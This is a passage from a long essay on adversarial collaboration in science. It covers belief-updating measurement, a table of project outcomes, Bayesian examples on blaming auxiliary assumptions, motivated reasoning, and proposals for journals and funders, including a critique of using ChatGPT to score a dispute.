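The survey's authors were not neutral either. Tetlock and Clark advocate the method, and both worked on the study of political rigidity, one of the projects surveyed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds adversarial collaborations on consciousness, helped pay for the survey. But Isch and colleagues plainly reported the pattern of self-serving answers and published their data, so there is little sign that they tried to make the method look good.

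### Ratings before and after

Researchers can better measure belief updating by asking each adversary, before and after the result, how probable their hypothesis is. The second answer can then be compared with the probability obtained by applying the Bayes factor to the first.

Suppose an adversary is 80% confident in a theory (odds of 4 to 1), and the result counts against it with a Bayes factor of 4. Their confidence should fall to 50%. If it falls only to 70%, they have made a third of the change the evidence calls for, but years later they could still honestly say that they had updated. An adversary in a different test could honestly report no change and be right not to have updated, because the result was equally probable under both theories.

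Few adversarial collaborations have such ratings. One is the minority-face study, in which Mellers and colleagues found that the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Another is a 2023 project on the risk of an AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side's forecasts moved substantially towards the other's.

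Rivals' views can converge even when only one side moves towards the other. If one adversary is 90% confident in a hypothesis and the other is 20% confident, a result that favours it with a Bayes factor of 9 should raise their confidence to about 99% and 69%, provided both update correctly. The gap shrinks from 70 points to about 30, even though the first adversary has become more confident in their original view. Readers therefore need each side's figures, as well as the gap between them, to tell who moved.

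Ratings also don't show what caused a change. In the AI project, six of the worried participants became less worried, but three of them attributed this to new attention to the risk from policymakers and the public. A comparison group of similar people who did not take part would help separate the effect of the collaboration from that of outside events.

In the INTREPID consciousness project, the theorists recorded their confidence in each prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes low-confidence predictions. If a prediction of this kind fails, a theorist can reasonably keep almost all of their confidence in the theory. To measure belief updating, the researchers would also need the theorists to rate their confidence in the theory.

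Other researchers have collected such ratings from scientists who were not adversaries. For *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama thesis, 1,096 psychologists read about studies that other teams were going to repeat, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. After seeing the replication results, they changed their estimates considerably, but not enough.

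In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, several teams analysed the same data to see whether religious people report greater well-being. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found the hypothesis more plausible than before, 10% less plausible, and 45% had not changed their view. The scale had only four points, so it could miss small changes in confidence that a scale from 0% to 100% would have recorded.

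Without ratings, readers have to rely on what adversaries publish, and a large collaboration on smiling shows the limits of this. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) brought together advocates and critics of the idea that facial expressions influence feelings, along with researchers with no strong view. The 3,878 participants posed happy and neutral expressions in one of three ways. The main analysis used the 1,504 who met strict criteria, such as not having guessed the study's purpose.

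On a seven-point scale, a happy pose raised happiness by 0.49 when people copied a photograph of a smile and by 0.40 when they followed instructions to move particular muscles. When they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, the difference was only 0.04. The team had predicted similar effects for all three. The pen did show an effect when the team relaxed its criteria to include everyone, so the joint paper calls the evidence for the pen less clear.

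The critics therefore put their names to the conclusion that posing a smile can make people slightly happier. But the published results don't include how confident anyone was in the effect before and after the experiment, so it is impossible to tell whether the experiment persuaded the critics or they had half expected the effect.

### The outcomes, project by project

The table sorts the main collaborations by what the adversaries said or published afterwards. "One side conceding" means a camp accepted a result it had predicted against. "Convergence" means the camps' stated views or confidence moved closer together. "Agreement on conditions" means the adversaries agreed that the answer depends on the circumstances or what researchers measure. "No visible change" means the main disagreement remained, even if someone admitted a failed prediction.

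| Dispute | Outcome | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements and recall (2015) | One side conceding | All agreed there was no effect in this study, but not about future variations | Cowan and colleagues |
| Working memory (from 2016) | Convergence | Minor changes made the theories' predictions more alike | Cowan and colleagues |
| Accuracy prompts (2024) | Convergence | Both camps accept an effect among Republicans | Fleischman's interview with Pennycook |
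| Academic freedom (2025) | Convergence | Joint conclusion that the evidence supports both motives | *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* |
| Minority faces (2026) | Convergence | Confidence ratings moved closer | Mellers and colleagues |
| Goal-setting (1988) | Agreement on conditions | The experimenter's manner explained the conflict | *It Was Science at Its Best* |
| Regret (1998) | Agreement on conditions | Some old regrets are wistful and others painful | Gilovich and colleagues |
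| Expert intuition (2009) | Agreement on conditions | Intuition needs regular surroundings and feedback | Kahneman and Klein |
| Police line-ups (2017) | Agreement on conditions | Two investigators agreed when confident witnesses are accurate | Cowan and colleagues |
| Smiling and happiness (2022) | Agreement on conditions | Clear effect in two tasks, unclear in the third | Coles and colleagues |
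| Income and happiness (2023) | Agreement on conditions | The pattern depends on how happy people are | *Income and Emotional Well-Being* |
| Political rigidity (2025) | Agreement on conditions | The answer depends on the measure of politics | Bowes and colleagues |
| Short-term memory (1997) | No visible change | The authors disagreed about the results and compromised on the text | Cowan and colleagues |
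| Linda (2001) | No visible change | Separate discussions with opposed interpretations | Cowan and colleagues |
| Spending as a loss (2005) | No visible change | Kahneman kept his view in another paper that year | *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* |
| Staring (2006) | No visible change | The authors left both explanations open | Schlitz and colleagues |
| IIT and GNWT (2025) | No visible change | Both camps admitted failed predictions and kept their theories | Ferrante and colleagues; Dehaene |
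| AI catastrophe (2023) | No visible change | Forecasts stayed far apart | Forecasting Research Institute |

The only concession, a narrow one, came from the 2015 project, in which the researchers had preregistered conflicting expectations about whether moving the eyes from side to side helps people recall a list of words. Those who expected an effect accepted that none had appeared, but did not rule out that one could appear in future.

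Some of the classifications are debatable. The Linda project could count as agreement on conditions, since both men accepted that the filler items mattered. The accuracy-prompt project could count as a concession by the camp that had reported "little to no effect" among Republicans, but the evidence for that is an interview with its opponent. Most of the other sources are the adversaries' own papers, where they had incentives to sound reasonable and to protect their theories.

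Dividing the number of rows in each class by eighteen would not give a success rate, because these are mostly well-known projects that produced a publication, and nobody knows how many others collapsed. The rows are also not independent. Kahneman took part in five of them, so his willingness to work with critics, and to keep his own view afterwards, affects more than a quarter of the table. A success rate would also require judging how far each result should have moved the adversaries, since "no visible change" may have been the correct response to a weak result.

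## Why does an agreed test so rarely end a dispute?

An adversary may be right to keep a theory after a weak result, but it is harder to explain why people keep one after a result they had agreed would count against it. Kahneman first noticed this about forty years before his Edge lecture, while running experiments on apparent motion with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in the effect they were studying. In February, when they were planning a joint presentation for a November conference, Kahneman suggested finding out by then which of them was right.

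Kahneman would design a study that he thought Treisman could not explain, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it was entirely compatible with her view. He would design another study, and the same thing would happen. Eventually Treisman lost patience and designed a critical test of his theory. He accepted the challenge, the result favored her, and he "rejected the rejection". They gave two talks in November that avoided the disagreement, and took another eight years to publish the experiments.

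Kahneman called this sudden ingenuity a gain of 15 IQ points. He meant that people can explain surprises that they could not anticipate.

### Forwards from a theory, backwards from a result

The further experiments in Kahneman's 2001 protocol were meant for second thoughts like these, which are hard to have in advance. To anticipate hers, Treisman would have had to find an extra assumption that, combined with her theory, led to a result the theory seemed to rule out. Most assumptions she could have added would not have done so, and she had little reason to keep looking because she did not expect that result. It was easier to concede provisionally that the result would contradict her theory.

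Once she knew the result, she could consider only assumptions that would produce it, which made the search much smaller. Kahneman did the same with the filler items in the Linda project.

Under the protocol, adversaries already say beforehand how they would interpret an unwelcome result. They could also imagine that the result had already occurred and write down their best explanation for it. The team could then measure or control the factors they blamed. However, an imagined result may not make people think as sharply as a real one does, and Kahneman's account is based mostly on his memory of his own disputes.

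An explanation that a theorist comes up with after seeing the result may still be true. But that result can't count as evidence for it, because the theorist chose the explanation to fit the result.

### Theory or assumption?

When a test goes against a theory, its defenders can usually blame an auxiliary assumption instead. The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*).

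Blaming an assumption can lead to a discovery. Astronomers had long known that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were no further planets nearby. Their calculations pointed to an unknown planet, Neptune, which astronomers saw through a telescope a year later.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called such a change progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be right, and degenerating if it only saves the theory from the latest failure. Astronomers made a progressive change when they explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, because Neptune was then found close to where they had predicted.

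Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, and many astronomers reported seeing it. He died convinced that it existed, but Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Astronomers could check the predictions from both of Le Verrier's proposals, so nobody could have told from their form alone which would succeed.

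Lakatos's distinction is therefore more useful for judging a series of repairs than for judging a newly proposed one. Cowan and colleagues also point out that each theorist may consider their own path progressive and a rival's degenerating, for example because they disagree about which evidence is valid or important.

### A believer and a sceptic

Even rational adversaries can still disagree widely after a fair test. Suppose a believer is 80% confident in a theory and a sceptic is 20% confident. Both are 60% confident in an auxiliary assumption, such as that the instruments are sensitive enough, and both consider it independent of the theory. If the theory and the assumption are both true, a result that counts against the theory has a 5% probability. Otherwise, it has a 50% probability.

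The first step is to work out how probable the result is if the theory is true, allowing for the chance that the assumption is false:

P(result | theory true) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23

If the theory is false, the probability is 0.5. The Bayes factor against the theory is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.2. Each person then updates:

Believer: (0.8 × 0.23) ÷ (0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.184 ÷ 0.284 = 64.8%

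Sceptic: (0.2 × 0.23) ÷ (0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.046 ÷ 0.446 = 10.3%

The believer and the sceptic started 60 points apart and are still 54.5 points apart, although neither has made a mistake. They now also disagree about the assumption. The believer's confidence in it falls from 60% to about 30%, because a faulty assumption would explain how a theory the believer thought was probably true could fail. The sceptic's confidence falls only to about 55%, because the sceptic already thought the theory was probably false and has less need of another explanation.

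If both had been 95% confident in the assumption, the probability of the result under the theory would have been 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.0725. The same result would then have reduced the believer's confidence in the theory much more.

| | Assumption held with 60% confidence | Assumption held with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor against the theory | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Believer, starting at 80% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
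| Sceptic, starting at 20% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Gap, starting at 60 points | 54.5 points | 33.2 points |

### Making the assumption harder to blame

The main design lesson is to test the doubtful assumption separately, preferably before the main experiment. Adversaries can't make a test stronger just by saying they are 95% confident.

Checking an assumption can sometimes end a dispute by itself. In the 1920s, the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson got conflicting results about whether radioactive bombardment made materials emit charged particles. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing the flashes on a screen that would indicate particles, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when there could be no particles. Gershman uses the case to show how researchers can discredit a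 claim by discrediting the assumption behind it.

Repeating a study helps surprisingly little if every repeat depends on the same assumption. If the unwelcome result in the example occurred three times in a row with the same design, the believer would fall only to 61.6%. Further repeats could never bring the believer below 61.5%, because the assumption might be wrong every time:

0.8 × (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 61.5%

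Gershman takes this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who derived it for a result that completely rules out the combination of theory and assumption. By contrast, three studies that each relied on a different assumption, held with 60% confidence, would lower the believer's confidence in the theory to 28%. Running one design in several laboratories protects against local mistakes, but adversaries also need designs that could not all fail for the same reason.

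Theorists should also state the assumptions precisely. Chis-Ciure found that the preregistered criteria for Cogitate's synchrony test did not limit IIT's prediction to one brain rhythm, although the published paper and IIT's advocates both described the prediction as being about the gamma rhythm. The documents therefore do not settle whether synchrony in a slower rhythm would have counted as a success. Nautilus' *Finding the neural correlates to consciousness is still a good bet* recommends that theorists also state in advance how central each prediction is to their theory.

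### Justified persistence and motivated reasoning

The believer in the example stays fairly confident without wishful thinking. Gershman emphasises that a strong prior belief can rationally shift the blame onto an assumption, and he contrasts this with motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true.

People whose views move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence may be reasoning correctly. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one that it does not. Each group became more convinced of its original view. Many psychologists took this as a sign of irrationality, but if readers already suspect researchers of slanting their results, an unwelcome study may mainly increase that suspicion. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* argues more generally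 that much of the evidence for biased updating comes from studies whose results do not clearly conflict with Bayesian reasoning.

Adversaries could provide better evidence by rating their confidence in both the theory and the assumptions before and after the result. In the example, a believer's confidence in the assumption should fall from 60% to about 30%. If it falls to 5%, the believer has blamed the assumption more than the evidence justifies.

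If someone later tests the excuse and finds that the assumption was true after all, the believer's confidence in the theory should fall from 64.8% to 28.6%. Believers who keep the same confidence and blame a new assumption look much more like motivated reasoners, especially if they do it repeatedly.

Adversaries should also apply the same doubts to favourable results, because a doubtful assumption weakens the evidence from a success as well as from a failure. If the result had favoured the theory, the Bayes factor would have been only 0.77 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.5, and the believer's confidence should have risen from 80% to 86%. Chis-Ciure describes a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which theorists credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on an assumption. He reports that Dehaene, in his reply to Cogitate, treated the mathematical core of IIT as something the experiment could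 not test, but read some of the results as confirming the core of his own theory.

Chis-Ciure proposes writing down, for every possible result, which part of the theory it would count against and what the theory's advocates would change. Advocates could then claim a success only for a part of the theory that they had put at risk. This would expose a double standard, but it would not show whether wishful thinking was the motive. Two camps that barely agree on a measure may also struggle to agree on what to write down for every result.

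Another sign of motivated reasoning is avoiding information. Gershman describes a study in which people received feedback on how their intelligence and looks compared with other participants'. Those who thought they ranked near the bottom were willing to pay not to find out. Kahneman saw something similar among psychologists studying behavioural priming, the claim that subtle cues change what people do. After others failed to repeat a famous study in which thinking about old age made people walk more slowly, he wrote a letter proposing that priming laboratories replicate one another's favourite results. Hardly anyone agreed to do it, and he concluded that they believed their findings but were not sure they could repeat them. But the letter leaked to the press within a week and angered many of them, which may also explain why they refused.

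Researchers can separate the two explanations more cleanly in the laboratory. In an experiment by Gershman and three colleagues, participants looked for gold by choosing between two mines. In one condition, a generous tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents of a mine with gold. In another, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks in the first condition and gold in the second could only have come from the mine itself, so a rational player should learn more from them. Participants did, but they also gave good news some extra weight overall. Both explanations could therefore apply to the same person. The participants had no theory or reputation to defend, so the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is among scientists.

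People may sometimes persist in a belief without having good reason to or wanting it to be true. In experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, people tried to pick out genuine suicide notes and received feedback on how well they had done. The experimenters then told them that the feedback had been a mix-up. Those who had heard that they were good at the task continued to think of themselves as empathetic. Those who had heard that they were bad at it also kept their lower opinion of themselves, which wishful thinking does not explain.

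Kahneman concluded from cases like these that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". This is too strong for adversarial collaborators, because about a third of them told Isch and colleagues that they had changed their minds.

### Keeping score over many studies

If a single test can justify only a small change, adversaries need a way to add up the results of several. In 2023 Corcoran and colleagues proposed Bayesian adversarial collaboration for this purpose. They argue that too much concern with falsifying theories has held adversarial collaboration back in neuroscience. In their scheme, the rivals turn their theories into models that assign a probability to each possible result. The rivals use these models to choose informative experiments, then score each theory by how well it predicted the data and keep a running total.

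If the studies are independent, their Bayes factors multiply. Five results like the one in the example, each relying on a different assumption, would give a combined factor of about 49 against the theory. The believer's confidence in the theory would fall to 7.6% and the sceptic's to 0.5%, narrowing the gap between them from 60 points to about 7.

The INTREPID project on consciousness plans to combine its experiments in this way. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes one set, in which participants judge distances across the blind spot, the small area where each eye sees nothing. The visual cortex has less tissue for this area, so IIT's advocates expect people's sense of space there to be distorted. The active-inference theorists expect judgements to be more variable but no less accurate on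 average. Neurorepresentationalists expect little or no distortion. The researchers have simulated each theory's predicted results so they can compare the real data with all three.

A small distortion would still be hard to score, because IIT and neurorepresentationalism could both accommodate it unless their advocates say how large a distortion they expect and how confident they are. A vague prediction is unlikely to fail, so its success should count as only weak evidence. Chis-Ciure notes that Corcoran and colleagues regard precise predictions as riskier bets that provide more evidence when they succeed.

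They also accept that a theorist can rationally blame a surprising result on other factors and barely change their mind. The scheme can therefore track how much support a theory has, but it can't force agreement on which assumptions are plausible. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) notes that people with very different starting beliefs will converge as data accumulate, but complains that some change those starting beliefs afterwards to cancel out the new evidence. Recording the starting beliefs as numbers beforehand would expose this kind of cheating, but the paper also says that many scientists are reluctant to put a number on their beliefs.

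Accumulating evidence is slow, however. Logie argues in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. Cogitate took about five years to present its first results, so five such projects in a row would take about 25 years.

### Can onlookers judge what the theorists can't?

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* questions whether adversarial collaborations are worth the effort. They take years, cover only a few of the more than two dozen theories of consciousness, and may not eliminate any, since scientists normally revise a theory in response to new evidence.

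Kahneman's answer to this charge was that a theory's path, progressive or degenerating, eventually becomes obvious to everyone "except perhaps the theorist". On this view, a collaboration can advance science even if neither adversary concedes. Cowan and colleagues similarly hope that researchers with no strong commitment will use the joint results to form a better-informed opinion.

One reason to expect this is that onlookers have less to lose by changing their minds. In the first version of the example, an onlooker who began at 50% should fall to about 32%, a larger move than either adversary's. Onlookers who know that both camps approved the method beforehand also have more reason to trust its assumptions, and so to move further. They will then take a theorist's later complaint about the method less seriously than the theorist does.

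Kahneman cited priming research as evidence that onlookers do change their minds. He said the researchers never conceded, but the field was "effectively dead" because everyone knew a graduate student would be unwise to stake a career on it. This shows that a field can move on without its leading researchers. But priming research lost credibility mainly because other scientists failed to replicate the studies, not because of adversarial collaborations, and Kahneman was giving his own impression rather than survey results.

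Daniel Kahneman was also an onlooker, in the dispute over priming studies, which he had relied on in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He publicly retracted the chapter when the evidence collapsed, but he could not think of a single important opinion that he had changed as a result. He no longer believed the studies but still held the view of the mind that they had seemed to support.

The best measurements of belief change come from the psychologists who revised their beliefs too little after seeing replication results. They were judging whether particular effects were real, which is easier than judging a theory that its advocates can revise. Onlookers may also remember a joint result selectively. For example, a later summary of the regret studies left out the despair that one side had predicted.

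Researchers could test Kahneman's answer directly with an experiment that nobody appears to have run. They would ask scientists outside a dispute how confident they are in each theory, then randomly assign them to read either the joint paper or separate papers in which each camp interprets the same data. If the joint paper moved readers' confidence closer to what the Bayes factors justify than the separate papers did, the collaboration would be giving onlookers something that the data alone did not.

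## Should journals and funders make the method standard?

Kahneman wanted adversarial collaboration to become standard, and in 2003 he wrote that journal editors could easily make it so. American Scientist quotes his proposal that editors require a published paper's critics and authors to make "a good-faith effort to explore differences constructively". Psychologists have campaigned for the method ever since, but few journals have acted.

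### From an appeal to a project

Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist, and his colleague Gregory Mitchell tried early on to recruit researchers whose work they disputed, and in 2009 they published "Adversarial collaboration aborted but our offer still stands". A 2013 blog post by the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values affect beliefs about science, named two journals that wanted to promote the method. Its author thought little had come of this, partly because adversaries did not want to work together. In 2016 Tetlock was looking for money for "Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments", according to Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania* (2016), which records a $500,000 grant for his forecasting work.

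Tetlock met the behavioural scientist Cory Clark at a conference in January 2021, and they later set up the Adversarial Collaboration Project. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that Tetlock had advocated the method for years without ever taking part in a collaboration. By July 2022 the project was running ten studies with several dozen researchers from some 30 institutions.

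No public count of completed studies appears to exist. At least two of the disputes the project took up, on political rigidity and accuracy prompts, have led to published papers. Others have moved slowly. In 2022 Clark described the first result from a dispute over whether people judge evidence by what they want to believe. Participants could tell good information from bad equally well whether or not it was welcome, but they rated unwelcome information as worse overall. The adversaries were already designing a second study. More than three years later, American Scientist called the project "still small and new" and listed this dispute as under way, along with two others the project had been working on in 2022.

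The Templeton World Charity Foundation has given the Adversarial Collaboration Project a grant for its first series of studies. The project also makes small awards. In its *Announcements* for 2023, it offers up to $5,000 for data collection to pairs or small teams of early-career researchers who preregister opposing predictions. The 2024 award went to two researchers studying intellectual humility and belief in conspiracy theories.

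In January 2026 the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Research Team* page listed eight people, including Clark as executive director and Tetlock as chair of the board. Several had their main posts elsewhere. The project was still operating but was too small to organise collaborations for a whole discipline.

### What the advocates propose

Kahneman proposed that the critic and the original author try working together before the journal printed a comment. In *Keep your enemies close*, Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues went further and proposed "institutionalizing adversarial collaboration" in peer review. In *Adversarial collaboration: An undervalued approach in behavioral science*, Ceci, Clark and colleagues (2024) repeated the call and listed 60 debates they thought would benefit.

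Advocates also want journals to accept these studies before anyone knows the results. In this format, called a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analyses. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Isch and colleagues think adversarial collaborators especially need this promise, because they tend to reach qualified conclusions while journals prefer striking ones.

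A study of hiring shows how much can depend on the journal. In 2012 a team reported that science faculty were biased against a female job applicant. Jussim and a colleague doubted that the result would hold up, while two collaborators thought it more likely to. They planned three larger studies together. The journal that had published the original study rejected their plan, but *Meta-Psychology* provisionally accepted it. Jussim later reported that they had found a bias against male applicants, which neither side had predicted. A journal that waited for the results before deciding might have been reluctant to publish them because they were unwelcome, or too eager because they were sensational.

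American Scientist proposes that funders offer special grants for controversial or high-stakes questions, and add a bonus to ordinary grants for researchers who work with their opponents. It also suggests that journals create a separate category of article for the results.

The most aggressive proposal is to treat a researcher's refusal to work with an adversary as informative. Tetlock and Mitchell discussed what such a refusal signals, according to the Cultural Cognition Project. According to American Scientist, researchers who decline risk being replaced by someone with less at stake, who may defend their claims less diligently.

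A refusal, however, is weak evidence that a researcher privately doubts their theory. If 80% of researchers with private doubts would decline an invitation, and 60% of confident researchers would also decline because they are busy or dislike the critic, the Bayes factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. An onlooker who put the chance of private doubts at 50% should raise it only to 57%. Publicising refusals would also put pressure on junior researchers, who have good reasons to avoid spending years on somebody else's dispute. Inviting another advocate of the theory is a better response, provided the paper says that the original author declined.

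### Who has adopted them?

*Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* is the clearest case of a journal encouraging the method. The Association for Psychological Science's *Call for Papers* invites adversarial collaborations for a special collection in the journal, especially registered reports in which one side expects a finding to replicate and the other does not. It directs authors to the Pennsylvania project for advice and possible funding. The call was open by April 2024, when the *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science Submission Guidelines* (2024) linked to it, and was still open in August 2026. The journal has announced no figures for submissions or published papers.

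It doesn't require critics to collaborate, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Current Announcements* invited commentaries on a large replication study, whose authors would reply to all of them. Kahneman had hoped that adversarial collaboration would replace this format of commentary and reply.

The practice of accepting papers before their results are known has spread much further, but as a reform for research in general. At least 22 journals of the American Psychological Association offer it, according to the petition *Adopt Registered Reports at Psychological Methods*. Rival researchers can use these journals without waiting for a special category for adversarial collaborations.

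The Templeton World Charity Foundation stands out among funders. In *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects*, it calls the method its "signature approach to grantmaking". Besides its consciousness programme, the foundation has paid for research on the method itself. Its *Next-generation Adversarial Collaboration* records $260,000 for the psychologist Susan Fiske, from 2023 to February 2026, to study the wider groups that adversaries belong to. These groups may ignore what their representatives agree.

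| Proposal | Known adoption | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Critics must try joint work before publishing a comment | No journal appears to require it | None |
| Journals accept a study before its results | Common in psychology, for all kinds of study | A few adversarial examples, such as the hiring study |
| A separate journal category | One journal's special collection | No figures announced |
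| Dedicated grants | Templeton; small awards from the Pennsylvania project | Several consciousness projects, and awards for 2023 and 2024 |
| Refusal counts as informative | No journal or funder appears to have a formal policy | None |

A public funder can support the method without a dedicated programme, as the UK's Economic and Social Research Council did with the working-memory project.

### Cost, status and compulsion

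Clark (2022) warns potential participants that adversarial collaborations are harder, take longer and are more likely to go off course than other projects. But she argues that they correct errors faster and stop researchers from wasting time on dead ends. Some people surveyed by Isch and colleagues agreed that arguing about methods beforehand had saved them arguments later. Such savings are plausible when the alternative is ten years of critiques and rejoinders, but many disputed papers would never have led to such an exchange, so the extra work would save nothing in those cases.

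The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who has taken part in a couple of these projects, likes the method but doubts it can spread. He said that scholars in many fields have worked hard to destroy each other, and called it a fantasy that they would spend several stressful years collaborating. In his experience, the method works best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong, and he did not think it right to force others to take part. Jussim answered that these are practical difficulties, not objections in principle, and that preregistration also seemed hopeless for years before it became common.

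Jussim's reply gives good reason to ask more people to try the method, but not to require it. Reluctant adversaries can comply with a requirement by attending meetings and vetoing every design. Editors would do better to offer a collaboration and publish the critique if either side declines. Otherwise an author could block criticism by refusing to cooperate, or by agreeing and then delaying.

Compulsion is worse when the researchers have unequal status. A doctoral student who has found a mistake in a famous professor's work should not have to negotiate with that professor before publishing it. Isch and colleagues recommend a trusted arbiter and participants at several career stages, and the Pennsylvania project's awards avoid much of the problem by pairing early-career researchers. An arbiter can protect the student during the project, but the professor could still write an unfavourable reference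 years later.

### Two sides, compromise and false balance

One participant told Isch and colleagues that the format "really pushes the idea that there are two (and only two) 'sides'". Isch and colleagues agree that many theories in social science hold only in some circumstances, and they prefer to present the method as a way to add nuance rather than as a contest. Projects can also include more than two camps, and the working-memory and political-rigidity projects each tested three positions. Even so, a researcher who thinks the question itself is badly framed has no obvious place on the team.

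Rivals may also settle for a design that neither would have chosen. Advocates like that each side can veto methods it considers fatally flawed, but a veto can also remove the test that most threatens a theory. In the rigidity project, only one of 44 measures was acceptable to all the adversaries. That measure may have been the fairest, but readers can learn little from the study about the kinds of rigidity that the other 43 were meant to capture. One remedy is to let each side add a test of its choice, with the opponent's objections recorded before the data come in.

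False balance is a more serious danger, because a joint paper with equal numbers on each side can make a fringe position look respectable. In the dispute over ultra-processed food, for example, some researchers want to base public health policy on the concept, while others think it adds nothing to information about nutrients. Ullian (2026), in *A conflict of visions in nutrition science*, recommends adversarial collaboration on this dispute, encouraged by journals and funders. She also notes that the food industry has exploited divisions among academics to weaken regulation, and that some critics of the concept have no industry ties. A company that benefits when experts appear evenly split could gain from a joint project even before the project produced any results.

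Rivals can agree on a method without conceding that the evidence is evenly divided. Believers in precognition held about half the seats on the panel that approved the Transparent Psi Project's method, and the result still went against them. Editors can further reduce the risk of making the evidence look evenly divided by asking for a summary of earlier evidence in the joint paper and inviting only adversaries who have a testable prediction. If one side only wants to keep the argument going, the editor should publish an ordinary critique or nothing.

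Adversarial collaboration is poorly suited to disputes over values, however the editor chooses the team. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026), a guide from a group that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, says the method is also less likely to work when people disagree about what counts as valid evidence. Tetlock similarly says that in policy disputes, if one camp fears wrongly rejecting a claim and the other fears wrongly accepting it, they may demand different amounts of proof from the same study. He told Berger that this is "a moral rather than a scientific commitment". He also said that the method would ideally have a powerful central authority to make the parties behave reasonably, whereas Clark had so far relied on persuasion.

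### Should somebody declare a winner?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains that adversarial collaborations are rare and seldom decisive, and that the adversaries agree only that "more research is needed". In *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations*, a January 2026 post on the Replication Index blog, he proposes using AI, which he argues has no stake in the result, to declare a winner so that the field can move on.

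Schimmack tried this on his own argument with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet about z-curve, a method Schimmack helped develop for estimating how many unfavourable results researchers have left unpublished. ChatGPT wrote a mock football report in which Schimmack won 5–4. It awarded goals for arguments and recorded "own goals" for mistakes such as a hostile tone, but left the own goals out of the score. The score would have been 8–6 if they had counted for the opponent, as they do in football.

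The trial was not neutral, because Schimmack was a party to the dispute and asked for the verdict himself. The report addressed him as "you" and ended by advising him not to reply again. In a fairer test, both sides would agree on the instructions, hide their names and run the comparison several times with the order of the arguments reversed, though the model could still favour the side that argues more fluently.

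Schimmack is right that readers need a clearer verdict than two opposed discussion sections, but naming a single winner would often mislead them. A study can refute one of a theory's predictions and support another, as the Cogitate experiment did for IIT. An arbiter could publish a verdict on each preregistered prediction, with a Bayes factor where possible. Readers would then know which of each side's predictions had failed, even if neither adversary admitted it.

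### Sampling many conditions at once

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, think the problem starts earlier, with the habit of running one experiment at a time. Their main example is whether a group performs better than the same number of people working separately. Some studies find that groups do better because members share information and correct mistakes, while others find that they do worse because members make less effort or fall into conflict. Nobody designed these experiments to be comparable, and they differ in their tasks, incentives, time limits and much else, so combining them afterwards can't show which differences matter.

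Almaatouq and colleagues propose integrative experiments. Researchers first list the features that might affect the result, including the circumstances of the experiment and the kinds of people taking part. Each combination of these features is a possible experiment, and all the possible experiments together form the "design space". The researchers run a sample of these experiments, develop theories that fit the results, and test the theories on further experiments sampled from the design space.

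The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of features that can vary. Ten features with three settings each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, experiments. No team could run them all, so a theory has to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

In the Linda collaboration, the adversaries used five descriptions, with zero, one or five filler items, and recruited either paid students in Ohio or unpaid volunteers at Berkeley. They ran 12 of the 30 possible combinations (5 × 3 × 2) for the Linda story. An integrative experiment would have varied the fillers and the participants separately, instead of testing five fillers only at Berkeley.

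But someone still has to choose the features, and Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024) reply in *Assume a can opener* that a team of like-minded researchers can leave out conditions that would count against its theory, or explanations that its field considers taboo. The title comes from a joke about a stranded economist who plans to open a can of food by assuming a can opener. Clark and colleagues think Almaatouq and colleagues similarly assume that scientists are disinterested. They would amend the proposal by having adversaries, perhaps from dozens of camps, draw up the design space together.

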